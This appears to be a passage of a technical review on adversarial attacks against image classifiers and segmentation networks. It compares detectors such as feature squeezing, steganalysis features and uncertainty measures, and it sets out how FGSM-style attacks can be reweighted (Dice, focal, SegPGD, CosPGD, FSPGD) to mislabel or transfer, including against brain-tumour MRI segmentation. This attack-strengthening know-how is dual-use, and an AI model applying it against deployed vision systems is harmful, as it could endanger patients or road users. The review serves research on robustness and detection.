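Feature squeezing needs no adversarial images for training. The program runs the network on the image as received and on a simplified copy, made by smoothing the image or reducing its number of colour levels. It flags the image if the two predictions differ greatly. Simplifying a clean photograph should hardly affect the prediction, but simplifying an attacked one may remove enough of the added noise to bring back the correct label.

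For example, the toy classifier might give cat, chicken and dog the probabilities 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099 for the original file and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for the smoothed copy. The absolute differences add up to 1.20, out of a maximum of 2, so a detector with a threshold of 1 would flag the image.

In the flat patch, averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours reduces the typical noise from 2 levels to about 0.67, if the signs are independent. Cutting the colour depth from 8 bits to 3 puts the values from 96 to 127 into one group, so the 118s and 122s become identical again. With ε = 8, however, the patch contains 112s and 128s, which fall into different groups, so cutting the colour depth makes the noise stronger.

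This may partly explain why a related method by Ryu and colleagues, which compares the network's uncertainty before and after reducing the colour depth, works less well against strong attacks. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, and also point out that feature squeezing has to run the network several times per image.

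Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, applied the same idea to segmentation. They blurred each road photograph and used mean IoU to compare the network's labels before and after. Blurring also removes detail from clean photographs, which could cause false alarms, so they used networks trained to handle changes of scale. They tested two targeted attacks, DAG and Houdini, but not FGSM. The blur test separated clean and attacked images about as well as their main method, which compares overlapping crops.

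### Steganalysis features

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial changes to accidental steganography, and Liu and colleagues followed up by using established steganalysis tools to detect such changes. Their simpler detector calculates 686 numbers, known as SPAM features, from an image. These describe how the difference between one pair of neighbouring pixels predicts the next differences in the same direction. A set of linear classifiers, trained on clean and attacked images, then classifies the image as clean or attacked.

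Before the attack, a difference of 0 between neighbouring pixels in the flat patch is always followed by another 0. After the attack, the chance of this falls to 0.5 if the signs are independent. SPAM features detect such shifts even when the average brightness and the histogram look normal.

The larger Spatial Rich Model (SRM) has 34,671 features. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and records patterns in the errors. Subtracting the predictions removes most of the picture and leaves the noise. The table gives detection rates followed by false-alarm rates for both detectors on ImageNet photographs.

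| ε (levels out of 255) | SPAM, FGSM | SPAM, iterated FGSM | SRM, FGSM | SRM, iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3% / 5.1% | 94.1% / 6.0% | 97.9% / 2.4% | 97.0% / 3.3% |
| 4 | 95.6% / 4.3% | 94.7% / 5.2% | 98.2% / 1.9% | 97.2% / 2.9% |
| 6 | 96.3% / 3.5% | 95.5% / 4.4% | 98.6% / 1.7% | 97.6% / 2.5% |
| 8 | 97.1% / 2.9% | 96.0% / 3.9% | 99.0% / 1.1% | 98.1% / 2.0% |

Optimised attacks were harder to catch. Against DeepFool, SPAM caught 84.8% of the images with 14.5% false alarms, and SRM caught 94.9% with 5.6%. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, SPAM caught 67.8% with 30.4% false alarms, and SRM caught 90.9% with 11.9%.

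Liu and colleagues improved both detectors by giving more weight to pixels with large gradients, because they considered these pixels more likely to have changed. With this weighting, SPAM's detection rate for FGSM at ε = 2 rose from 94.3% to 97.0%. That reason doesn't fit FGSM, which changes pixels with large and small gradients by the same amount, so the weighting must help in some other way.

These rates are probably too optimistic for practical use, because Liu and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same attack. Bonnet and colleagues also tried SRM features but couldn't reproduce the results, detecting only 72.0% of FGSM images at a 5% false alarm rate. They suggest that the gap may be due to rounding to whole levels or to finer attacks. The average change in their attacks was less than half the smallest that Liu and colleagues tested.

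A colour version of the features raised the detection rate to 83.3%, probably because FGSM's separate signs for red, green and blue also disturb the relationship between the colours.

Liu and colleagues say their method works poorly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are too small. However, *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that a simple linear filter reliably detected PGD on MNIST at several settings. The digits have plain black backgrounds, where noise is probably easy to find, so this result may not hold for photographs.

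### Detection for segmentation networks

A segmentation network's output gives a detector much more information than a single label does. The main method of Xiao and colleagues takes two square crops of the same photograph, each 512 pixels wide and shifted from the other by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction. It runs the network on each crop and uses mean IoU to measure how well the labels agree where the crops overlap. It repeats this for several random pairs, averages the scores, and flags the photograph if the average is lower than for clean images.

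The method works because a pixel's label depends partly on its surroundings. An attacker designs the noise for the whole image, and a crop removes some of the noise the attack relies on. In tests on Cityscapes, a single pair of crops gave an AUC of 92% to 97% against Houdini. Five or more pairs gave 100% against both Houdini and DAG.

An AUC of 100% means that some threshold separates all the attacked images in the test from all the clean ones. However, both attacks in the test force the network to output a chosen picture, such as a cartoon of Hello Kitty. Ordinary FGSM doesn't, so its errors might agree better from one crop to the next and be harder to detect. Checking five pairs of crops also requires ten runs of the network.

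Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, use only the output from the original run. At each pixel, they calculate the entropy of the class probabilities, which is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. The entropy is 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.85 for probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. They also measure the total probability of the classes not chosen and the gap in probability between the top two classes.

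Maag and Fischer average these three measures over the image and also take the average probability of each of the 19 Cityscapes classes, which gives 22 numbers per image. The simplest detector flags an image by its average entropy alone. Some others learn what is normal from clean images, and another uses logistic regression trained on clean images and one kind of weak attack. Maag and Fischer then tested the detectors on other attacks.

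*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extended the tests to five networks, using ε = 4, 8 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale for FGSM and iterated FGSM. Larger FGSM steps were easier to detect because they changed more labels. Targeted FGSM was easier to detect than untargeted FGSM, perhaps because aiming for the least likely class leaves the network more uncertain.

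Untargeted iterated FGSM was harder to catch, even though it is a stronger attack. It made networks label large areas with only a few classes, often with great confidence. Maag and Fischer had already found that the average entropy in such cases could be lower than for a clean image. A detector would miss such an image if it only looked for high uncertainty, but could catch it by also checking for unusually low uncertainty.

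The best detection accuracy, averaged over all the attacks and networks, was 89.36%. This figure counts both missed attacks and false alarms, and Maag and colleagues chose the best of 40 thresholds for each case after seeing the results. A detector with a threshold set in advance would probably do worse. Detection was less accurate for the two transformer networks, which the attacks disrupted less.

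Görnhardt and colleagues try to make attacks easier to detect by changing the network's output. Their network has a series of outputs between 0 and 1 instead of one output per class, and each class has its own pattern of zeros and ones, called a Hadamard code. Any two patterns differ in exactly half of their positions.

For example, the codes could be 1010 for road, 1100 for car and 1001 for person. If the network outputs (1, 0.1, 0.9, 0) at a pixel, this matches a 90% chance of road and a 10% chance of car. But (1, 0.8, 0.9, 0) would require a 90% chance of road and an 80% chance of car, which total more than 100%. The closest valid answer is 55% road and 45% car, which misses two of the outputs by 0.35 each. The detector uses these errors as a sign of tampering.

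Clean images also produce errors where the network is uncertain, for example at the edges of objects. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore train a small model on clean images to predict the size of the error at each pixel from the network's confidence there. In one version, the model predicts a level that the error should exceed at about 15% of the pixels in a clean image. The detector flags images in which the share is much higher.

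This method needs one run of the network and no adversarial images for training. Görnhardt and colleagues report that it detects attacks at least as well as earlier methods. However, it requires a network trained with the new codes, whereas the uncertainty method works with an existing network.

Görnhardt and colleagues say that an uncertainty detector trained on FGSM does well on related attacks but poorly on those of Metzen and colleagues. Maag and Fischer had reported up to 96.89% accuracy in detecting one of the Metzen attacks, which removes people from street scenes. The two groups may have tested different versions of the detector, since Görnhardt and colleagues describe one trained on full entropy maps, while the 96.89% came from averages.

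Other recent methods again use data from inside networks. *EGRNet* (2026) presents a segmentation network that uses the activations of its intermediate layers to flag attacked inputs. Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, compare statistics of features from two standard image classifiers to protect robots' vision systems.

### Breadth, size or a fixed step?

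An FGSM change leaves a trace because its signs vary from one pixel to the next. Its breadth, size and fixed step can only make that trace stronger or weaker. If every pixel in the flat patch of 120s rose by 2, the change would match FGSM's in breadth, size and fixed step, but the result would be a flat patch of 122s. All the neighbours would still match, so a detector based on pixel differences would find nothing.

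Within a single attack, larger changes are easier to detect. Raising ε from 2 to 8 cut the share of FGSM images that SPAM missed from 5.7% to 2.9% and nearly halved its false alarms.

The fixed step matters much less. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, iterated FGSM moved values by one level at a time, so the total change to each value could fall anywhere between −ε and ε. SRM still detected 98.1% of these images at ε = 8, compared with 99.0% for FGSM. Even this small gap may be because iterated FGSM makes smaller changes on average.

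The SRNet results also show that software can detect a change that affects only a small share of an image's values. Bonnet and colleagues' images contain only whole-number values, so each changed value adds at least 1 to the square of the change's Euclidean length. A change with a length of 84, the average for PGD, can therefore affect at most 84² = 7,056 of the 150,528 values, or 4.7%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 54% for FGSM, yet SRNet detected the two attacks equally often.

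A weaker detector may benefit more from a broad or large change. Using SRM features, Bonnet and colleagues detected 72.0% of FGSM images, 65.0% of PGD images, and 79.5% of DDN images. DDN made smaller changes than FGSM, so total size doesn't explain the order of the detection rates. None of these experiments varied one property while keeping the others fixed. The best reading is that irregular signs create the trace, size strengthens it, and detection requires neither full coverage nor a fixed step.

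### False alarms when attacks are rare

Detectors that catch FGSM have often failed against attackers who plan for them. Even against other attackers, a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because clean images usually far outnumber attacked ones.

Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 images, 100 of them adversarial, and checks them with a detector that has SRNet's rates of 93.5% detection and 5% false alarms. The detector would flag about 94 of the adversarial images and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 536 would be correct.

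| Share of images attacked | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, as in the first row. Liu and colleagues got their best FGSM result with the weighted version of SRM at ε = 8, which detected 99.4% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 0.7% of clean ones. If one image in 10,000 were attacked, about 1.4% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

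SRNet's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one clean image in 10,700, for half of its alarms to be correct at that rate of attack. Measuring a rate that low takes far more images than these experiments used. Liu and colleagues had 10,000 test images, on which such a detector would raise about one false alarm on average.

Using several detectors can increase false alarms. Liu and colleagues suggest running a separate detector for each common attack, since the defender doesn't know which one to expect. If four detectors each wrongly flag 2% of clean images, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 7.8%.

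For a self-driving car, even a false alarm rate of 5% would be hard to manage. At 30 frames a second, the detector would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms a second, or 5,400 an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove some of them, but consecutive frames look alike, so one false alarm is likely to be followed by another.

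## Attacking a network that labels every pixel

FGSM works on a segmentation network as it does on a classifier, except that the loss is the average of the losses at all pixels. The attacker computes one gradient with respect to the input image and shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Summing the losses instead of averaging them makes the gradient larger but doesn't change any signs, so the altered image is the same.

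### Many labels depend on each input value

The attacker can choose only one direction for each input value, but that value can affect thousands of labels. Suppose brightening a value by one level changes the losses at three output pixels by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. These add up to −0.1, so FGSM darkens the value. Darkening it by one level raises two of the losses by a total of 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.4, raising the total loss by 0.1. Three separate attacks, each targeting one output pixel, would have raised the losses at their targets by a total of 0.9.

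The attacker also has fewer input values per label. A classifier that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust and one label to change, while a road photograph of 1024 by 512 pixels has only three values for each label. But the labels aren't independent, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and the network computes their labels from much the same part of the image. A change that alters one pixel's label therefore often alters its neighbours' labels too.

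### Plain FGSM on early segmentation networks

In 2017, Arnab and colleagues tested this version of FGSM on eight kinds of segmentation network, using 346 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 500 from Cityscapes. They tried eight values of ε, from 0.25 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. They measured the IoU ratio, which is a network's IoU on attacked images divided by its IoU on clean ones.

Even at ε = 0.25, a change so small that rounding to whole levels would normally erase it, every network lost at least 9% of its score. At ε = 32, the damage depended heavily on the dataset. PSPNet's IoU ratio fell to 2.5% on Cityscapes but only to 27.9% on PASCAL VOC. Dilated-Net's fell to 2.8% on Cityscapes and 12.2% on PASCAL VOC.

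With large ε on Cityscapes, a single step did more damage than an iterated attack. However, the attacks in the main comparison had different goals, because only the iterated one was targeted, at the class the network rated least likely. Arnab and colleagues suggest that training on Cityscapes may make networks more vulnerable to single-step attacks because its street scenes vary less than the photographs in PASCAL VOC, but they didn't test this.

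Larger or more accurate networks weren't always more robust. Networks built on ResNet, an image classifier with shortcut connections between layers, were generally more robust than those built on the older VGG design. E-Net, whose weights take up 1.5 MB, was about as robust on Cityscapes as the 512.6 MB Dilated-Net until ε reached 4. PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean photographs, but DeepLab v2 was more robust.

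The most robust version of DeepLab v2 processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. FGSM noise computed at one scale can be much less effective at another. At ε = 8, the full-size version's IoU ratio fell to 37.7% with noise computed for that version, but only to 93.6% with noise computed for the half-size version. These networks are now old, so their robustness rankings are mainly of historical interest.

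### Pixels that are already wrong

In the averaged loss, every pixel has the same weight, but some contribute far more to the gradient. For cross-entropy after softmax, the derivative with respect to the logit of the true class is p − 1, where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. Suppose that four pixels have the following probabilities:

| Probability of the true class | Size of the gradient | Share of the total |
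|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 32.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 60.9% |

The pixel with a probability of 0.05 supplies 61% of the total, although the network already mislabels it, so raising its loss further doesn't add another error. Including the logits of the other classes doubles each gradient size, so the shares stay the same.

Pixels that the network already gets wrong affect even a single step from a clean image. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) measured an accuracy of 93.1% for an ordinary PSPNet on clean Cityscapes images, so about 7% of the pixels were wrong before any attack. If the network gave the true class a probability of 0.99 at every correct pixel and 0.05 at every wrong one, the wrong pixels would supply 88% of the gradient. Real predictions are more varied, but a small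 share of errors can still have a large effect on the direction of the step.

In an iterated attack, the number of mislabeled pixels grows with each successful step. If the attack ignores these pixels completely, a change that affects other pixels can push them back to the correct label.

### Dice loss

One remedy is to replace the pixel losses with a loss for the whole mask. The Dice coefficient is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. If each mask has 6 pixels and they share 4, the coefficient is 8/12, or 0.67, while the IoU is 0.5. To get a usable gradient, the attacker replaces the predicted mask with probabilities:

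D = (2 × Σpᵢyᵢ + γ) / (Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ + γ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that pixel i belongs to the object, yᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The loss is 1 − D, and FGSM takes a signed step that raises it.

If the four pixels in the table make up the whole object, D changes equally fast with each probability. The gradient on each logit is then proportional to the slope p(1 − p), which is 0.0099, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.0475 for the four pixels. The badly mislabelled pixel's share of the total gradient drops from 61% to 12%, while the share of the pixel at 0.5 rises from 32% to 63%.

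Dice loss also gives small objects more influence. When the prediction is nearly perfect, the derivative of D with respect to each probability inside an object of n pixels is about 1/(2n). A pixel in an object of 100 pixels therefore counts 100 times as much as one in an object of 10,000. This makes the loss attractive for medical scans, where a tumour may fill only a small part of the image.

In *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used FGSM with Dice loss to attack a network that segments brain tumours. (This is not the group that studied steganalysis.) They had MRI scans of 283 patients and kept a fifth for testing. Their 3D U-Net labelled each point as background or one of three kinds of abnormal tissue. They set ε to 5% of the maximum pixel magnitude, which would be about 13 levels on a 0 to 255 scale. The iterated attack took ten steps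 of 0.5% each.

| Attack | Dice, tumour core | Dice, enhancing tumour | Dice, whole tumour | PSNR of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.821 | 0.668 | 0.748 | – |
| FGSM | 0.561 | 0.370 | 0.549 | 27.7 dB |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.342 | 0.230 | 0.393 | 27.9 dB |
| Targeted iterated FGSM | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.486 | 29.5 dB |

The targeted attack was meant to make the network label everything as dead or non-enhancing tumour tissue. The printed formula for this attack has a plus sign, but the text describes minimising the loss for the target, which requires a minus sign.

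These results show that FGSM works with Dice loss, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether it works better than cross-entropy. Some of their scores also differ between tables. Another table gives the undefended network a whole-tumour score of 0.890 before the attack and 0.676 after FGSM with the same ε, and a tumour-core score of 0.467 after the attack instead of 0.561. Both tables show a large drop. Liu and colleagues call the changes visually subtle but don't report a test with radiologists, and a PSNR below 30 dB suggests that an attentive viewer might see the noise in smooth areas.

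### Using a different loss from training

Goodfellow and colleagues defined FGSM with the loss used in training. Wang and Xu (2024), in *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, found that another loss can make the attack stronger. They trained four networks of the U-Net type to outline the stomach, small bowel and large bowel in MRI slices. The training loss combined Dice loss with focal loss, which for each pixel is

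−(1 − p)² × ln(p)

The factor (1 − p)² reduces the weight of pixels that the network already labels well, so training concentrates on the hard ones. In an attack, this worsens the imbalance. In the four-pixel example, focal loss would raise the badly mislabelled pixel's share of the gradient from 61% to 79%.

Wang and Xu attacked all four networks with ε = 0.009 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 2.3 levels out of 255, and scored only the slices that had a mask. The table gives Dice coefficients, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

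| Network | Parameters | No attack | Cross-entropy | Focal | Focal and Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with VGG | 18 million | 0.751 | 0.406 | 0.511 | 0.577 |
| U-Net with ResNeXt | 96 million | 0.784 | 0.387 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| U-Net with EfficientNet | 67 million | 0.799 | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| U-Net++ with EfficientNet | 68 million | 0.802 | 0.375 | 0.433 | 0.471 |

Cross-entropy worked best against every network, and the training loss worked worst. The larger share of wrong pixels may explain why focal loss did worse than cross-entropy, but not why adding Dice loss weakened the attack further, since Dice loss should shift the gradient away from those pixels. Wang and Xu didn't test Dice loss alone, so the cause isn't clear.

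They also say that the two EfficientNet networks, which were the most accurate on clean scans, were the most vulnerable. This holds for the two weaker attacks, but under cross-entropy the U-Net with EfficientNet lost the smallest share of its score, 43%, compared with 46% to 53% for the others. The finding that size and vulnerability are hardly related rests on only four networks, one dataset and one value of ε. The advantage of cross-entropy is better supported because it appeared in all four networks.

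### Weighting the pixels

Other remedies keep the cross-entropy at each pixel but change its weight. Agnihotri and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, describe SegPGD, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022 as an adaptation of PGD to segmentation. SegPGD separates the pixels into correct and wrong ones at each step and weights their losses differently. In simplified form, the loss is

(1 − λ) × (sum of losses at correct pixels) + λ × (sum of losses at wrong pixels)

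The attack starts with more weight on the pixels that the network still labels correctly, then gradually shifts weight to the mislabelled ones so that they don't return to the correct label. In the four-pixel example, the badly mislabelled pixel supplies none of the gradient when λ is 0, 34% when λ is 0.25, and the original 61% when λ is 0.5.

CosPGD, which Agnihotri and Keuper developed, replaces this division into correct and wrong pixels with a gradual weight. At each pixel, it calculates the cosine similarity between the network's output vector u and a vector v with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

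c = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The attack multiplies each pixel's loss by c before averaging. For two classes with probabilities that add up to 1, c is 0.99 when the true class has a probability of 0.9, and 0.05 when it has a probability of 0.05. A pixel therefore has less influence on the average as its prediction moves away from its label.

This works as intended only if the attacker treats c as a fixed number when computing the gradient. As p approaches 0, the product of c and the cross-entropy also approaches 0. If the gradient included changes in c, raising the product would push a badly mislabelled pixel back towards its correct label.

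Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, tried two other weightings. The first multiplies each pixel's loss by e^E, where E is the entropy of the class probabilities. This gives more weight to pixels the network is uncertain about, on the theory that they are closer to a decision boundary and easier to change. The second sets the loss to zero wherever the network gives a wrong class a probability of at least 75%. Pixels misclassified with less confidence stay in the loss because they could easily change back to the correct class.

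The next table gives each pixel's share of the gradient under the different losses, for two classes and with all weights held fixed.

| Loss | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.6% | 6.4% | 32.1% | 60.9% |
| Focal | less than 0.1% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 78.9% |
| Weighted by entropy | 0.5% | 6.0% | 43.3% | 50.2% |
| Dice | 2.5% | 22.6% | 62.9% | 12.0% |
| Weighted by cosine similarity | 1.9% | 19.4% | 68.9% | 9.7% |
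| Confidently wrong pixels dropped | 1.6% | 16.4% | 82.0% | 0% |

These are shares of the gradient at the network's output, and the effect on the image also depends on how strongly each input value influences each logit. None of the losses gives the confidently correct pixel more than 2.5% of the gradient, so a single step tends to change labels that were already uncertain. An iterated attack can gradually lower the probability of the correct label at a confidently correct pixel, which gives that pixel more influence in later steps.

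An attacker can use Dice loss, cosine weighting or either of Maag and Fischer's weightings with a single FGSM step. SegPGD changes its weights between steps, so it needs several steps for the changes to matter. With one step, λ is a single number, and setting it to 0 removes from the loss every pixel the network already mislabels.

### How much the weights help

Maag and Fischer tested their weightings on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC with four networks, at ε = 4, 8 and 16. They measured the share of mislabelled pixels and the drop in mean IoU. Their weightings made both single-step and iterated FGSM more effective at larger ε. Dropping confidently wrong pixels worked better than weighting by entropy, as expected from the shares in the table, and combining the two gave no additional gain.

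Entropy and three simpler measures of uncertainty gave similar results, though the gap between the two most likely classes did worst. A step chosen for the whole image won't always push a pixel towards its nearest decision boundary, so measures that include every class may be more useful.

The weightings added almost no time. On DeepLabv3+, one of the networks, FGSM took 0.16 seconds per road photograph with or without them, and a 20-step attack took 3.07 seconds with them and 3.01 without. ALMA prox, a stronger attack that searches for the smallest change needed to mislabel most of the image, took about 65 seconds. Iterated FGSM at ε = 16, with confidently wrong pixels dropped, came close to ALMA prox's success rate in 3% to 5% of the time.

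PGD improved the most, with the share of mislabelled pixels rising by up to 62.5 percentage points. On Cityscapes, plain PGD often made the network give every pixel the same wrong label. Otherwise, it changed the labels of only a few pixels. The large gain therefore partly reflects how badly plain PGD did with these settings, and isn't good evidence of the typical gain for FGSM.

Maag and Fischer also compared their method with one by Qu and colleagues, which weights pixels by certified radius, the distance within which a change is guaranteed not to alter a pixel's label. With changes limited to 0.004 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about one level, the certified-radius method mislabelled 82.5% of pixels on PASCAL VOC. Maag and Fischer's method, which drops confidently wrong pixels, mislabelled 99.7% and took 3.7 seconds per image, compared with 5.2.

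Agnihotri and Keuper compared a single step of CosPGD with FGSM on PASCAL VOC. They don't give the pixel scale for ε, so the values are useful only for comparing the two attacks. The table gives mean IoU after each attack.

| ε as reported | U-Net, FGSM | U-Net, CosPGD | PSPNet, FGSM | PSPNet, CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.2% | 39.8% | 42.4% | 38.0% |
| 0.3 | 38.2% | 34.4% | 36.7% | 30.2% |
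| 1.0 | 13.6% | 21.7% | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| 2.0 | 3.8% | 9.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Cosine weighting helped by 1 to 7 points at small ε, but FGSM was clearly stronger at ε = 1.0. Agnihotri and Keuper discount FGSM's results at that ε and above because its images were very noisy, while CosPGD's were cleaner at the same ε. However, two signed steps of equal size should have nearly the same PSNR, whatever the loss. CosPGD's random start would reduce the average change somewhat, and other differences in the set-up may also have made its images cleaner. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

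Step size causes a similar problem in their iterated results. With the limit ε set to 0.03, they used a step of 0.01 for SegPGD and 0.15, five times the limit, for CosPGD. They also tested CosPGD with the smaller step in additional tests on a U-Net.

| Number of steps | SegPGD, step 0.01 | CosPGD, step 0.01 | CosPGD, step 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.1% | 36.8% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 21.2% | 27.6% | 12.1% |
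| 10 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 8.0% |
| 40 | 6.8% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

These are again mean IoU values, so a lower value means a stronger attack. With equal step sizes, CosPGD was the weaker attack throughout. Agnihotri and Keuper argue that it needs larger steps because its weights are smaller, but the sign function removes any overall scaling of the loss. They didn't report SegPGD with a step size of 0.15, so SegPGD's disadvantage may come mostly from its smaller steps.

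### How mean scores hide failures on small objects

A good average can hide the complete loss of some objects. Suppose that one image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100. After an attack, the network still finds 9,000 pixels of the large bird but none of the small one, with no false detections. There are two ways to calculate the score for birds:

- Adding up the pixels across both images before dividing gives 9,000 / 10,100, or 89%.
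- Calculating IoU for each image and then averaging gives (90% + 0%) / 2, or 45%.

The usual mean IoU adds up the pixels for each class across the whole dataset and averages over the classes, so large objects dominate. Halmosi and colleagues recommend also reporting the image-wise mean, which gives each image equal weight. They ran ten attacks on networks at ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and kept the most damaging result for each image. All ten attacks were iterated or optimised, so their results don't measure plain FGSM.

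The difference was clearest for a network that Croce and colleagues had trained on adversarial images from PASCAL VOC. The attacks reduced its class-wise mean IoU from 72.1% to 32.8% and its image-wise mean IoU from 74.1% to 13.2%. In the examples that Halmosi and colleagues show, small birds disappear from the mask while much of a large bird remains.

Background pixels can also make a network look more robust than it is. They make up 74% of the PASCAL VOC validation set. A larger version of the same network still labeled 70.6% of all pixels correctly after the attacks, but only 55.5% of the pixels outside the background. An attack on the averaged pixel loss can also be biased toward large areas, since they contribute more terms to the average.

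Halmosi and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of loss matters less when an attack takes hundreds of steps. On Cityscapes, a normally trained DeepLabv3 had an image-wise mean IoU of 51.2% before the attacks. An attack using ordinary cross-entropy reduced this to 1.4% after 200 steps. After 300 steps, an attack that ignored pixels the network already mislabeled reduced it to 1.5%, and one with SegPGD's weighting reduced it to 1.7%. These small gaps don't show which loss is best, because the attacks also adjusted their steps in different ways.

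Against networks trained on adversarial images, no single attack was always the strongest. For one DeepLabv3 trained entirely on PGD examples, the attack using SegPGD's weighting left an image-wise mean of 17.7%, and the one using ordinary cross-entropy left 20.7%. Using the strongest of all ten attacks on each image lowered the mean to 15.9%. For a similar network trained on SegPGD examples, ordinary cross-entropy was the strongest individual attack.

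### Transfer between segmentation networks

An attack that works well on one segmentation network may do little to another. Arnab and colleagues made adversarial images for the full-size version of DeepLab v2 at ε = 8 and tested them on FCN8, another network built on ResNet. The iterated attack was stronger on DeepLab v2, where it reduced the IoU ratio to 15.5%, compared with 37.7% for single-step FGSM. But it transferred less well, reducing FCN8's ratio only to 80.3%, while FGSM reduced it to 63.5%.

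In *FSPGD*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) found that weighting the pixels doesn't solve this problem. They made adversarial images to attack a PSPNet built on the 50-layer ResNet, then tested them on three other networks. They used PASCAL VOC, with ε = 8 and steps of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives mean IoU.

| Attack | PSPNet, 50 layers (attacked directly) | PSPNet, 101 layers | DeepLabv3, 101 layers | FCN with VGG |
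|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 78.4% | 82.9% | 59.8% |
| PGD | 7.7% | 54.7% | 59.4% | 45.7% |
| SegPGD | 5.4% | 54.1% | 59.0% | 45.4% |
| CosPGD | 1.8% | 56.6% | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| FSPGD | 3.4% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 19.8% |

CosPGD did the most damage to the network that Park and colleagues attacked directly, even though all the attacks used the same step size. This differs from Agnihotri and Keuper's equal-step results on U-Net, so the best weighting may depend on the network. But on the three other networks, CosPGD did slightly worse than plain PGD, and SegPGD did only marginally better.

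FSPGD doesn't use the network's output labels. It compares the features in a middle layer, the lists of numbers with which the network describes each part of the image. One part of its loss is the average cosine similarity between the clean and attacked image's features at the same positions. The other measures how similar the attacked image's features are to each other in places that looked alike in the clean image, such as two wheels of a bicycle. With T steps, the combined loss at step t is

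(t/T) × (similarity to the clean image) + (1 − t/T) × (similarity within the attacked image)

The attack is meant to lower both similarities, so it should step against the gradient, but the published algorithm has a plus sign, which would raise them.

Most of the benefit comes from moving the features away from those of the clean image. On the 101-layer DeepLabv3, this part alone reduced mean IoU to 18.1%, compared with 61.9% for the other part alone and about 17% for both together. The choice of layer matters more. With features from the end of the network's ResNet section, mean IoU on that target was still 72.0%, probably because later layers are more specific to the network the attacker used.

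Plain FGSM can't use FSPGD's loss because it computes the gradient at the original image. The clean and attacked features are identical there, so their similarity is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. FSPGD avoids this by first adding random noise to the image and then taking several steps.

FSPGD's lead over the other attacks in the table is partly due to their weakness. DI, a method for improving transfer between image classifiers, reduced the 101-layer DeepLabv3 to 35.3% without any features designed for segmentation. FSPGD still did much better, and it also led on Cityscapes, where it reduced the same type of network to a mean IoU of 3.2%, compared with 22.0% for PGD. Park and colleagues didn't include single-step FGSM in these tests, so their results don't show whether it still transfers better than iterated attacks between newer networks.

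## FGSM*: steering Segment Anything towards a chosen mask

A network trained on Cityscapes predicts fixed classes, whereas SAM outlines whatever object the prompt points to, without naming it. An attacker therefore has no class label to push the model away from, but can pick a mask and push the model towards it. Jankowski and colleagues did this with a modified FGSM that they named FGSM*, which isn't a standard term.

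### SAM and its prompts

The technology company Meta released SAM in 2023. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, describe its three parts:

- The image encoder, a large transformer network, turns the image into a grid of features.
- The prompt encoder turns the prompt into features of the same kind.
- The mask decoder combines the two and computes a logit for every pixel.

The image encoder accounts for most of SAM's computation, but it runs only once per image. After that, SAM can process each new prompt in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. An attacker who repeats the signed step has to run the encoder forwards and backwards every time, because each step changes the image.

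A prompt can be one or more points, a box or a rough mask. The paper "Segment Anything" also reports a preliminary experiment with text prompts, but the program that Meta released doesn't accept them. LangSAM, a separate open-source program, accepts text by using GroundingDINO, a network that finds objects matching a description. GroundingDINO draws a box around the object, and SAM uses the box as its prompt.

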